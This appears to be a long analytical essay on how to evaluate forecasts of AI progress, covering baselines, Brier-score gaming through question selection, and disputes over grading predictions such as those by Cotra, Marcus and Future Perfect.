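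On SWE-bench Verified, the margin depends on the starting value. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of 71.7%. From that start, "no change" has an error of 9.2 points, only slightly more than the median's 7.1. But Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that score, because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. The best score under their rules had reached 62% in December, which gives "no change" an error of 18.9 points. Since the outcome had to meet the same rules, 62% seems the fairest start. The starting value for Cybench was also out of date. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for an earlier OpenAI model, but the organisers didn't know about that result. Starting from 45% reduces the error of "no change" to 37 points, still well above the median's 20.

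It is easy to beat "no change" when forecasting a benchmark record, as a slightly better rule shows. The rule assumes that AI will close half of the remaining gap to 100% in a year. From the original starting values, this gives 77.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 67.5% on Cybench and about 62% on OSWorld, all closer to the outcome than the survey's median. On FrontierMath it gives 51%, which is much further from the outcome than the median. These results don't show that the respondents lacked insight, because anyone who invents a rule after seeing the outcomes can find one that does well. For a fair comparison, a reviewer would have had to write the rule down in December 2024.

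The Metaculus crowd from early 2025 is a fairer baseline than "no change", though only 8 to 15 people had answered each of these questions. It was closer than the survey's median on Cybench, OSWorld and, very slightly, revenue, which it expected to be $16.3 billion. The survey's median was closer on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The survey's median therefore only tied with the Metaculus crowd, although it beat "no change" on nearly every question.

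Extending a trend might have given a better forecast of revenue. Survey respondents were shown that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Sixteen more months at that pace would take it to about $18 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's revenue was on course to grow tenfold in the fifteen months to the end of 2024, and the same pace would add about $6 billion. The total is close to $25 billion, much closer to the actual $30.4 billion than the median forecast of $16 billion. But the survey also gave OpenAI's revenue for June 2024, $3.4 billion, and extending the slow growth from June to August would have given only about $12 billion for the three companies together.

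Epoch AI found that many respondents had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year from a starting value that was too low because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August. Epoch AI put the right value for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, so the low starting value explains only part of the miss. Respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

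The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI dropped one of the areas, persuasion, and the other three questions resolved yes. The median forecasts for those three were 60%, 65% and 30%, which gives a Brier score of 0.26. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 from a coin flip, but far better than the 0.47 from Manifold's yes-rate for AI questions or the 1.00 from predicting no change. Three questions are limited evidence, but they show that a coin flip can be the strongest of the simple baselines.

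### Eight days in December 2024

Cotra registered her answers to the survey on 13 December 2024, when the record on FrontierMath was 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%. A "no change" forecast made before the announcement would have been off by 38.7 points, but one made just after it would have been off by only 16.7. Judging Cotra against the later baseline would be unfair because it includes a result she didn't have when she answered.

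The announcement also makes the survey's median look better than it was. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before o3 was about 30 points too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other. Even the 24% may be too high as a starting value. It came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI, whose measurements settled the question, never got more than about 18.7% from o3.

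A forecaster's ranking can also depend on when the forecasts were made. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 in the survey, but 8th of the 138 people who answered before o3.

Cotra came third. In her review, she found she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, somewhat too high on public concern, and much too low on revenue. She had expected about $17 billion, roughly 3.8 times the starting value, which she remembered as $4.5 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, so a good part of her largest error came from the starting value the survey supplied.

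### Cotra's lists for 2026

For 2026, Cotra also listed tasks that she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, giving each about an 80% chance, and harder tasks that it probably wouldn't, giving each about a 20% chance. She reviewed both lists in August, and her verdicts are on Planned Obsolescence.

| Activity | Task at 80% | In August | Task at 20% | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
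| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour game as good as the cheapest on sale | Probably done | Make a much longer or better game | Not done |
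| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

It was unclear whether the prediction about a mathematics paper had come true, because AI had by then proved many new theorems, but people doubted that it could write them up unaided. Cotra thought AI had met the prediction in spirit. Overall, she judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

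AI has since made progress on *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released in 2026. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting of the series and up to 20% at the hardest. A system called AlphaDefect wins 80% of its games at the sequel's very hard "Ascension 10" level, according to a November report, *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生。142億回の決断と“先読み”で、猛者の領域に* (Kaneko, 2026). This result doesn't settle the prediction, because Cotra excluded systems trained specially for the game.

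The deadline is 31 December, so any score is provisional. If the August verdicts stand and the tasks marked "probably done" and "ambiguous" count as successes, AI achieved four of the ten. Cotra's Brier score is then 0.22, compared with 0.40 for a "no change" forecast that AI would still fail at all ten. If only the two clear successes count, her score is still 0.22, but the "no change" forecast does better, at 0.20. Assigning 50% to every task scores 0.25 in both cases.

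None of these baselines uses the relative difficulty of the tasks, which is the most obvious information in the list. Anyone can see that a wedding is harder to organise than a children's party, so ordering the tasks correctly within each pair took no special insight. Cotra needed insight to predict where the limit of AI's abilities would fall by December. Comparing the forecast with a crowd's probabilities for the same ten tasks, collected in January, would have tested that insight much better.

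Her numerical forecasts for the year already look too low. She expected the three companies' annualized revenue to reach $110 billion in December, and Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. She also expected a score of 80% to 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, and by September the score had reached 94%.

### The State of AI Report's 33 hits

The State of AI Report gives no probabilities for its predictions, so a reviewer has to estimate how likely the events were in order to judge its 33 hits in 69 graded predictions. The report rejects the coin flip as a benchmark but doesn't offer another base rate, and the verdict on its record depends almost entirely on which base rate the reviewer uses.

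If each of the 69 predictions had a 20% chance of coming true, someone who picked similar events at random would expect about 14 hits (69 × 0.20 = 13.8). Luck would typically shift that by three or four, so 33 hits would be very impressive. If each had a 45% chance, the expected number would be about 31, and 33 would be unremarkable.

The full list in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) suggests that the predictions' chances of coming true varied widely. Five predicted little change, for example that Nvidia's rivals would fail to weaken its position, that its purchase of the chip designer Arm would not go through, and that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. Four of these were hits and one was a partial hit. The prediction that a Chinese laboratory would make a significant research breakthrough was also fairly safe. At the other extreme,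 the Report predicted that a game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch, which was a miss.

Without the five status-quo predictions, 29 of the remaining 64 were hits, or 45%, so the easiest predictions don't explain the record by themselves. If a third of all 69 predictions had a 60% chance and the rest had a 20% chance, the expected number of hits would be 23, and the actual 33 would still be a good result. That mixture is a guess, but it seems more realistic than giving every prediction the same chance.

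The Report's remark that predicting nothing unusual would have scored well also needs qualifying. If partial hits count as events that didn't happen, always predicting the status quo would have been right on 39 of the 69, or 57%. That is above the Report's 48%, but below the roughly 80% expected if the events were as rare as the Report suggests and had been picked without skill.

The same problem affects the Report's comparison of topics. As of July 2026, it had scored 75% on industry predictions and 38% each on geopolitics and investment, counting partial hits as half. The Report attributes the gap to a better understanding of technology companies than of governments and dealmakers. Its industry predictions may also have been about events that were more likely to happen. Separate base rates for each topic would help distinguish the two explanations, but there were only four predictions each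 on geopolitics and investment.

Readers' probability estimates may be a better baseline for the next round. The Report has nine open predictions for 2027, ranging from AI laboratories launching products for cyberdefence to an AI-led attack that steals a leading model, and it invites readers to vote on them. A share of votes isn't a probability, since readers who all think an event is 60% likely could vote for it unanimously. If the Report asked for probabilities instead, and saved the answers before any of the events took place, it could compare its number of correct predictions with the number readers had expected.

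## How does the choice of questions raise or lower a score?

The forecaster who answered ten questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.06. The score would have been 0.01 on the eight easy questions alone and 0.26 on the two hard ones alone, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Luck explains part of the gap, since none of the events in the easy questions happened. But if the true chances were 5% for each of those events and 50% for each event in the hard questions, the same forecasts would still score 0.05 and 0.26 on average.

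People can choose questions to improve their scores. Lewis (2020) argues in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* that all the natural measures of a forecaster's record are open to distortion or gaming. In a trick Lewis calls "forecasting the obvious", a forecaster waits until the day before a question closes, sees that the event hasn't happened, and answers "no" with 100% confidence. Someone who does this often enough can bring their Brier score as close to 0 as they like.

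### When an honest answer makes the average worse

Sempere and Lawsen prove in a few steps that even an honest forecaster who knows every probability exactly can gain by skipping questions.

Suppose the forecaster has answered $N$ questions with an average Brier score of $S$, and the next event has a true probability of $q$. The best possible answer is $q$ itself, which has an expected score of $q(1-q)$. The expected new average is

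$$\frac{NS + q(1-q)}{N+1} = S + \frac{q(1-q)-S}{N+1},$$

so answering makes the average worse whenever $q(1-q)$ is larger than $S$. Now write the old average as $S = p(1-p)$, with $p$ no higher than 50%. The quantity $x(1-x)$ climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.25 at $x=50\%$, then falls again symmetrically. It is therefore larger at $q$ than at $p$ exactly when $q$ lies between $p$ and $1-p$.

A forecaster with an average of 0.16 has $p = 20\%$, because 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. That forecaster should expect any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80% to worsen the average. One question has only a small effect. After 20 answers, adding a question with a true probability of 50% would raise the expected average from 0.16 to about 0.164. But a forecaster who cares about the average has the same reason to skip every such question.

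Suppose a forecaster's average so far is $b^2$ and is better than 0.25, so that $b$ is below 50%. Any answer between $b$ and $1-b$ will then make the average worse, whether or not the event happens. For an answer $p$ of 50% or less, the best possible result is that the event doesn't happen, which gives a score of $p^2$. That is worse than $b^2$ if $p$ is above $b$. For an answer above 50%, the best possible result is that the event happens, which gives $(1-p)^2$. That is worse than $b^2$ if $p$ is below $1-b$.

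| Average Brier score so far | True probabilities that hurt it on average | Answers certain to hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 20% to 80% | 40% to 60% |
| 0.09 | 10% to 90% | 30% to 70% |
| 0.06 | 6% to 94% | 24% to 76% |
| 0.01 | 1% to 99% | 10% to 90% |

In the ten-question example, the forecaster averaged 0.01 on the eight easy questions. The 60% forecast scored 0.16 and raised the average to 0.027, even though it came true.

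The better a forecaster's average score, the more questions would be expected to worsen it. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities of a long supply of questions, spread evenly from 0% to 100%, would average about 0.167 by answering them all. Questions between 21% and 79% would be expected to worsen that average, and a new record that skips them would average about 0.091. Skipping everything between 10% and 90% would then bring the next record down to about 0.047. The forecaster gets this lower score by answering only one question in five, without knowing any more than before.

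Ajeya Cotra's lists of tasks for 2026 show how this incentive could deprive readers of useful forecasts. If her probabilities of about 80% and 20% were exactly right, her expected score would be 0.16. A forecaster with an average score of 0.10 would therefore expect publishing such a list to worsen that average. Yet a list of tasks near the limit of what AI can do is much more useful to readers than a list of near-certainties.

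### Which skill an average rewards

The mix of questions also determines which kind of knowledge most improves a forecaster's average score. In the example from Paleka and colleagues, half the events had a 5% chance of happening and half had a 50% chance. The forecaster who foresaw every rare event had a worse average than the one who only improved the score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15.

The forecaster with perfect foresight loses because the rare events left only 0.0475 of error per question to remove. Someone forecasting the even events could match that improvement by lowering their score to about 0.20. Correctly sorting the events into those with a 28% chance and those with a 72% chance would be enough.

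Paleka and colleagues conclude that no amount of skill with very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. If a set has equal numbers of both kinds of question, this is true when the rare events have a base rate below about 1%, but not when their base rate is 5%. Telling 40% events from 60% events improves the score by 0.01 per question, and perfect foresight of events with a 1% base rate improves it by 0.0099.

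Changing the mix of questions can reverse the two forecasters' ranking even if their skill stays the same. If rare events make up more than about 68% of the set, the forecaster who predicts them perfectly has the better average score. With 80 rare events and 20 even-odds events, that forecaster scores 0.05 and the other scores about 0.07.

Some of the most important questions about AI concern very unlikely events. If Cotra was right to give a 0.5% chance that humans would lose control of some AI systems in 2026, knowing the answer in advance would improve the expected Brier score on that question by only 0.005. Perfect foresight on twenty such questions would improve the total score by as much as lowering the score on a single coin-flip question from 0.25 to 0.15. An average Brier score therefore contains almost no information about whether someone is good at judging small risks of disaster.

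A rule that gives rare events more weight would help, but Lewis warns that forecasters could easily game it. They could say that rare events almost certainly won't happen, and get a good score most of the time and a very bad one occasionally. If eight independent events each have a 5% chance, the probability that none happens is about 66%. So about two times in three, someone who says 0% for all eight will beat someone who honestly says 5%, even under the ordinary Brier score.

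### Near-certain questions on a calibration chart

A calibration chart plots the share of events that happened against the probability the forecaster stated. The forecaster with ten questions has a poor chart, because the two differ by ten points at stated probabilities of both 10% and 60%.

Suppose the forecaster adds 90 questions such as whether a leading AI company will shut down next week, answers 1% to each, and none of these events happens. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts, falls from 10 points to 1.9, and the Brier score falls from 0.06 to 0.006.

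Charts often group a range of probabilities together, which hides the problem further. A single group for 0% to 10% would now contain 98 forecasts with an average stated probability of 1.7%. The chart would show a gap of 1.7 points there, and the ten-point error on the original eight questions would no longer be visible. Only the two 60% forecasts would still look wrong, and readers may well dismiss a group of two. A chart is much more useful if it also gives the number of forecasts in each group, so that readers can see how many were about events in real doubt.

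*Calibeating*, a theoretical paper on testing forecasters, concludes that experts should be judged by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. This helps catch a forecaster who is well calibrated but knows little. It doesn't help against a list padded with easy questions, because the padding improves both measures.

### Hard questions

Difficult questions can make a good forecaster look bad. *Calibeating* shows that if each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, even a skilled forecaster cannot do better than a coin flip in the long run.

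The base rate, or the share of events that happen, doesn't show how hard the events are to predict. If it rained on every odd day and stayed dry on every even day, the base rate of rain would be 50%, but anyone who noticed the pattern could get a perfect score of 0. So if a reviewer reports only that half the questions resolved yes, readers can work out how well someone could score by giving every question the same probability, but not how well an informed forecaster could.

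A single question of middling probability can also largely determine the score on a small set. Lewis forecast on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that groups some of its questions into "challenges", with results ranging from the top 0.1% to well below average. In the poor result, Lewis beat the crowd on most of the low-probability questions but did very badly on one of middling probability, which accounted for most of the difference in performance across the set.

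Organisers of forecasting tests often make their question sets harder on purpose. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a test for AI systems called Polymarket-Sim, which takes 30 events a day that should resolve the next day on the prediction market Polymarket. At scoring, it excludes events whose probabilities had already converged by the submission deadline. This is a sensible way to stop systems from earning credit for forecasting the obvious, but the same forecaster would get a worse Brier score on Polymarket-Sim than on an unfiltered set. If a similar filter removed the eight easy questions from the ten-question example, the score would rise from 0.06 to 0.26.

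One type of question can account for most of a test's difficulty. *SocietyBench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast social events, includes questions that ask whether the same event will occur within increasingly long periods, from 7 to 90 days. Removing these questions raised the average score of six models by 7.2 points (higher is better). Removing questions that asked about one fact in increasing detail, or questions that paired true outcomes with invented alternatives, changed the average by at most 0.8 points. The models tended to overestimate the chance that whatever was in the news would continue in the short term, and the questions about increasingly long periods revealed this error.

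### Balancing the probabilities

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test with equal numbers of unlikely, uncertain and likely events can penalise a forecaster for being well informed.

Researchers asked 24 language models to forecast events in simulated worlds. One simulator was FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. The researchers ran eight games to turn 60, then replayed each one 1,000 times from that point with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurs is a good estimate of its true probability $q$, which nobody can measure in the real world. With this estimate, the researchers can score a forecast $f$ by its squared distance from $q$, $(f-q)^2$, without the noise of a single outcome.

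The 750 questions were drawn from 23,241 candidates and had true probabilities between 5% and 95%. Each of five equal bands within that range supplied 30 questions at each of five deadlines. Because the candidates cluster near the ends of the range, this procedure included far more even-odds events than a random draw would have.

Lee and colleagues use a simplified case to show the danger. Suppose a forecaster knows how probabilities are distributed among all the candidate events but has no clue about any particular one. The best forecast is then the average probability, $\bar q$, for every question. If a designer secretly picks questions so that their true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this forecaster's expected error is

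$$\frac{1}{12} + \left(\bar q - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The $1/12$ is the variance of an even spread, and the other term is the error added by forecasting $\bar q$ when the selected questions average 50%. Someone who says 50% to everything has only the $1/12$, and so scores better unless $\bar q$ is also 50%.

If the average candidate event has a 20% chance, the informed forecaster's error on the selected questions is 0.173 and the coin flip's is 0.083, so the informed forecaster loses by 0.09. On a random draw of the same candidates, the informed forecaster would have won by the same amount.

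This result holds only if the designer selects on the true probability itself and the forecaster can't tell from the question or its background material which probabilities are high. The forecaster must also be unaware of the selection, since anyone who knew about it would answer 50%. Selecting on something the forecaster can see, such as the topic or the deadline, doesn't have this effect, because an informed forecaster can take it into account.

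In the actual test, a constant forecast of 50% had an error of 0.075 and beat all 24 models, the best of which had an error of 0.103. The question selection helped the constant but does not seem to fully explain this result. When Lee and colleagues reweighted the questions to undo much of the balancing within the set, the constant's error rose to 0.096, but it still beat every model. The models' forecasts were too low on average and correlated only weakly with the true probabilities (0.19). A base rate calculated from the other games had a correlation of 0.47 and an error of 0.074, so it narrowly beat the constant despite the selection.

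A separate set of 300 questions covered events with a true probability of 5% or less. Lee and colleagues scored these with a logarithmic rule, and the models' ranking largely reversed from the one on the 750 balanced questions, with a correlation of −0.70 between the two. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 came first on the rare events and 22nd on the balanced questions, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash came 18th and first. Models that generally gave low probabilities did well on the rare events, almost none of which happened, and badly on the balanced questions, where half the events happened. Someone could have presented either model as the best forecaster by publishing the results from only one set.

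### Leaving questions out after the outcome

The selection methods so far choose questions by something other than their outcomes, such as topic, market price or true probability. They can make a set easier or harder and can favour one forecaster over another. But each remaining question still resolves yes with its true probability, so a forecaster's best policy is still to report their real belief.

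Omitting questions because of how they turned out is worse. In the ten-question example, leaving out the 60% forecast that failed lowers the Brier score from 0.06 to 0.027 and raises the hit rate to 100%.

With more questions, leaving out failures can make a bad record look respectable. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance to each of 20 events and only ten happen. The forecaster is overconfident, and the Brier score is 0.29, worse than answering 50% every time. If a reviewer leaves out five of the ten failures, the score improves to 0.22. Ten of the remaining 15 events happened, or 67%, which is close to the stated 70%, so the forecaster appears well calibrated and better than chance. Dropping any five questions before the outcomes were known would have left the expected score at 0.29.

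An author can leave out failed predictions without being dishonest. Lewis notes that people tend to remember and report their successes more than their failures. An author who searches old posts for predictions may find only the ones that readers later praised.

Choosing questions by their outcome can also worsen a good forecaster's score. Suppose 100 events each have a 10% chance, ten of them happen, and a forecaster said 10% every time. The Brier score is 0.09. If a reviewer balances the set by keeping the ten events that happened and only ten that didn't, the score becomes 0.41, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. If the reviewer keeps only the ten that happened, the score becomes 0.81, while someone who always said 90% would score 0.01. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Lerch and others that identified this problem. Judging forecasts only when an extreme event has occurred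 rewards whoever exaggerated its probability. Reviews of who "saw it coming" after a dramatic advance in AI carry this risk.

Reviewers who grade only questions that have already resolved can select by outcome without noticing. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had resolved by January 2024. A question with that deadline can resolve so early only if the answer is yes. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another set was trivial for a similar reason.

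Suppose a forecaster predicted that AI would reach ten milestones by 2030. At the end of 2026, two have happened and eight are still open. Someone who graded only the resolved predictions would count two correct out of two, because none of the ten could have failed yet. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed. For a review of personal forecasts, that means grading every prediction whose deadline has passed and setting aside the rest, including those that have already come true.

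Writing questions after the outcomes are known causes related problems. Paleka and colleagues examined sets of questions that researchers had generated from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. They judged more than 90% of that set too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective. Someone who extracts predictions from an old essay is also tempted to look for passages that match what later happened.

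### Do strong forecasters pick easier questions?

The theorems show that forecasters can improve their scores by avoiding uncertain questions, but not that they do so in practice. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) tried to recognise good forecasters from the way they write. It treats raw Brier scores as unsuitable for comparing people because users of a forecasting site could lower theirs by choosing easier questions. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often users choose questions this way.

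Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and that this information improves estimates of ability beyond what the forecasts alone provide. The finding concerns only the number of questions answered, so good forecasters could still be choosing easier ones. It is slight evidence against that possibility, though, because someone who answers nearly every question has little room to be selective.

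Lewis's account of Good Judgment Open suggests that people sort themselves by topic. Political questions there tend to attract weaker forecasters, some of whom argue from loyalty to a candidate or from conspiracy theories. Niche and technical questions attract better ones, who may build a mathematical model and test it on past data. A forecaster who sticks to politics can therefore beat the crowd more easily than an equally good one who prefers technical subjects. Comparing people with others who answered the same question reduces the advantage of picking easy questions but creates one for picking questions with weak competition. Lewis's account is one person's impression of one site, but it is plausible.

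Forecasters can have good reasons to be selective about which questions they answer. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied unusually accurate forecasters, advises people to "focus on questions where your hard work is likely to pay off." Lewis sees some benefit in rewarding forecasters for beating the crowd, since it draws them to questions on which the consensus is poor. A specialist in computer chips who declines to forecast elections also avoids making an uninformed forecast.

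Sempere and Lawsen object that people need forecasts on the questions that matter to them, and that skill at finding easier questions isn't worth rewarding. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Forecasters add information when they choose questions they know about, because their probabilities on those questions are closer to the truth than other people's, but not when they choose questions that everybody knows the answer to. Both choices improve a raw Brier score, and the second often improves it more.

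How much selectivity matters also depends on how readers plan to use the forecaster's record. The chip specialist's record on chosen subjects is a reasonable guide to the next forecast if the specialist keeps choosing the subjects. It may be little help in judging how well the specialist would answer a question that readers bring, such as when AI will be able to replace most office workers. Forecasters can make their selectivity easier to judge by listing, before the outcomes are known, the questions they considered and decided not to answer.

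## How much do wording and grading rules decide the result?

Even with a fixed list of predictions, someone has to decide which came true. Precise wording leaves little room for argument. In his newsletter Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias made 50 specific predictions for 2025 and gave each an 80% chance. He reports that either 34 or 35 came true, depending on who is grading. He was overconfident either way, with a hit rate of 68% or 70% and a Brier score of 0.232 or 0.220.

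Vague predictions are much harder to judge because nobody can work out a base rate, or how often comparable predictions come true, without a rule for what counts as true. Suppose a prediction has two plausible readings, and each independently has a 50% chance of fitting events. A strict grader who requires both readings to fit will pass the prediction 25% of the time, while a generous grader who accepts either will pass it 75% of the time. If a forecaster with no insight makes seven such predictions, the strict grader should pass about two and the generous grader about five. Real readings usually overlap, which narrows the gap between graders, but it can still be larger than any difference in skill.

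The grader also chooses whether to give partial credit. Counting partial hits as half raised the State of AI Report's result from 48% to 57%.

### Gary Marcus's seven predictions

In March 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of large language models, posted seven short predictions for the year. In a year-end review, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not released.

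Marcus later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online discussion forum, for a critique. Habryka wrote an opposite for each prediction and asked which of the two fitted events better. He then scored each prediction from 0 to 1, for a total of 3.25 out of 7.

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's mark | Habryka's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
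| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little "moat" (lasting protection from competitors) | 0.8 | Ambiguous, since the leading companies stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | Nobody found one |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest ever |
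| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia made huge profits, and few companies shared the gains |

Habryka thought 4 out of 7 would also be defensible, but 5 would be a serious stretch. The predictions about a massive advance, adoption and profits account for 2.9 points of the 3.75-point gap between the two men.

On the first of these, Habryka pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had tested o3 by the end of 2024, and Marcus's prediction didn't require a public release. Marcus replied that he had explicitly used GPT-5 as the yardstick when almost everyone thought it was imminent, and that Habryka had given him no credit for being right about it.

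A commenter found market prices that partly support Marcus. In January 2024, a prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear before January 2025. A forecaster who confidently said otherwise would have beaten the market. But Marcus's wording also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5, so his prediction was more likely to come true than the market's implied 24%. By May, the median forecast for the release had moved to December, which made "no GPT-5 this year" close to an even bet.

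Another commenter noticed that the GPT-5 criterion depended on branding. If OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5, the grade could have been different for the same technical progress. This commenter leaned towards giving more weight to "no massive advance", but thought half credit would be reasonable.

The dispute over adoption depended on what counts as adopting a technology. Habryka said that every company was trying to put AI into its products, even in slow-moving industries. Marcus answered that many companies had tried AI, but that proofs of concept aren't adoption, and that surveys showed companies failing to get the returns they expected. The word "lasting" was also ambiguous. Habryka took the phrase to mean adoption that would be both modest and lasting, but admitted that Marcus might have meant adoption that would last only modestly. Both readings were hard to grade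 in December because much of the adoption was only months old.

Habryka counted the profits of Nvidia, which sells the chips. Marcus excluded chip makers in his review, though the original prediction didn't mention them. Marcus has the better case, because a split "7–10 ways" makes most sense if it refers to the 7–10 companies he expected to build models. A commenter who was otherwise critical of him agreed. But Marcus also wrote that most of the companies had lost money, which is hard to reconcile with seven or more of them sharing profits.

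Marcus called Habryka's reading "incredibly uncharitable". Some commenters sided with Marcus. One, who had not expected to, argued that GPT-5 had not arrived, that progress from making models bigger seemed to have slowed, and that even enthusiasts struggled to get useful work out of AI. Another agreed with Marcus that trying to adopt AI is very different from succeeding. Marcus and Habryka agreed about the price wars, but someone objected that a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month. Someone else replied that $20 now bought a far better product.

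### What inverting a prediction can show

A grader who writes down the opposite of a prediction has to say what failure would have looked like, which helps expose predictions that could hardly fail. Habryka applied this test to a prediction of "modest" adoption, saying that if AI's spread didn't refute it, he couldn't think of any technology whose spread would.

The test doesn't settle what the original words meant, though, and the grader usually writes the opposites after seeing the outcomes. Habryka's opposite of modest adoption was adoption either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history. The many outcomes between "modest" and "among the fastest ever" fit neither version well. He also changed his opposite of "no massive advance" after a commenter suggested a simpler one.

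Inversion also penalizes precise predictions. The opposite of "7–10 models" covers every other number, so it may well have been more likely from the start. A commenter noted that Marcus would have won the point by writing "7+", which is a safer but less informative prediction.

The test also doesn't measure difficulty. Marcus got a full mark for saying that nobody would solve hallucinations, although only a breakthrough within ten months would have proved him wrong. The commenter who suggested "7+" thought that much of the disagreement came from people's surroundings. In Habryka's circle, many people already expected dozens of GPT-4-level models by mid-2023, so 7–10 looked low, but it may have looked high to the people Marcus talked to. Each man was in effect comparing the prediction with what his own circle expected, and neither had a record of those forecasts.

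One commenter reworded Marcus's prediction about a massive advance to say that nobody would release a system in 2024 that improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, with the gain coming from larger-scale training. The commenter thought this version would have been fairly clearly correct, but also uncontroversial among people they knew. The more precise wording would have made Marcus right, but it would also have made clear that the prediction was an easy one, at least in that circle.

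### When unlikely events count as correct calls

Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, avoids much of this trouble by attaching a probability to each prediction and often spelling out the criteria. Under the grading rule in *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025), a forecast is a "correct call" if it gave more than 50% to an event that happened or less than 50% to one that didn't. The team counted 19 correct calls, four incorrect ones and two undecided. Counting each undecided forecast as half a win gives 20 out of 25, or .800.

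The first six forecasts on the list show how the rule treats unlikely events.

| Event in 2025 | Stated probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a major tariff bill | 20% | 0.04 |
| Trump dissolves the Department of Education | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | 30% | 0.09 |
| Jerome Powell is no longer chair of the Federal Reserve | 10% | 0.01 |
| Trump has a positive favourability rating | 25% | 0.0625 |
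| Musk and Trump are still friends at the end of the year | 40% | 0.16 |

None of the six events happened, so all six of Future Perfect's forecasts were correct calls. That count doesn't reflect how far each forecast was from 50%. Someone who put 49% on every event would also have made six correct calls, but with a Brier score of 0.24, which is worse than Future Perfect's 0.06. Even if Future Perfect's probabilities were exactly right, the team should have expected only 4.7 correct calls.

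Giving credit for saying that an unlikely event is unlikely is reasonable. Counting only the events that happened would have graded all six as failures. But under Future Perfect's rule, the expected result depends mostly on how unlikely the events are. If 25 events each have a 10% chance, anyone who gives each one a probability below 50% should expect 22.5 correct calls, or .900. That beats the team's .800 and requires knowing only that the events are unlikely. If the team had added 25 events with a 5% chance each to its actual list, it could have expected to raise its result from .800 to about .875.

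Future Perfect's detailed criteria also affected the grades. Its forecast on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, defined repeal as a bill that made at least three of five listed changes. By the grader's count, the budget law that Congress passed in 2025 made two. If the threshold had been two, the forecast would have counted as incorrect, the overall result would have been .760, and the squared error on that question would have been 0.49 instead of 0.09. Similarly, the forecast on whether Trump would dissolve the Department of Education required Congress to pass a law abolishing it, so sweeping staff cuts didn't count. These choices were fair because the author made them at the start of the year, before anyone could pick a threshold to get a particular result.

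### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The first claim has a number and a deadline, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. The second is almost impossible to refute because of the word "may".

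In September 2025, Palazzolo and Drew, in The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Coding Prediction Hasn’t Panned Out*, read the prediction as a claim about all code everywhere. They asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but its estimates were so far below 90% that the grade hardly depends on their accuracy.

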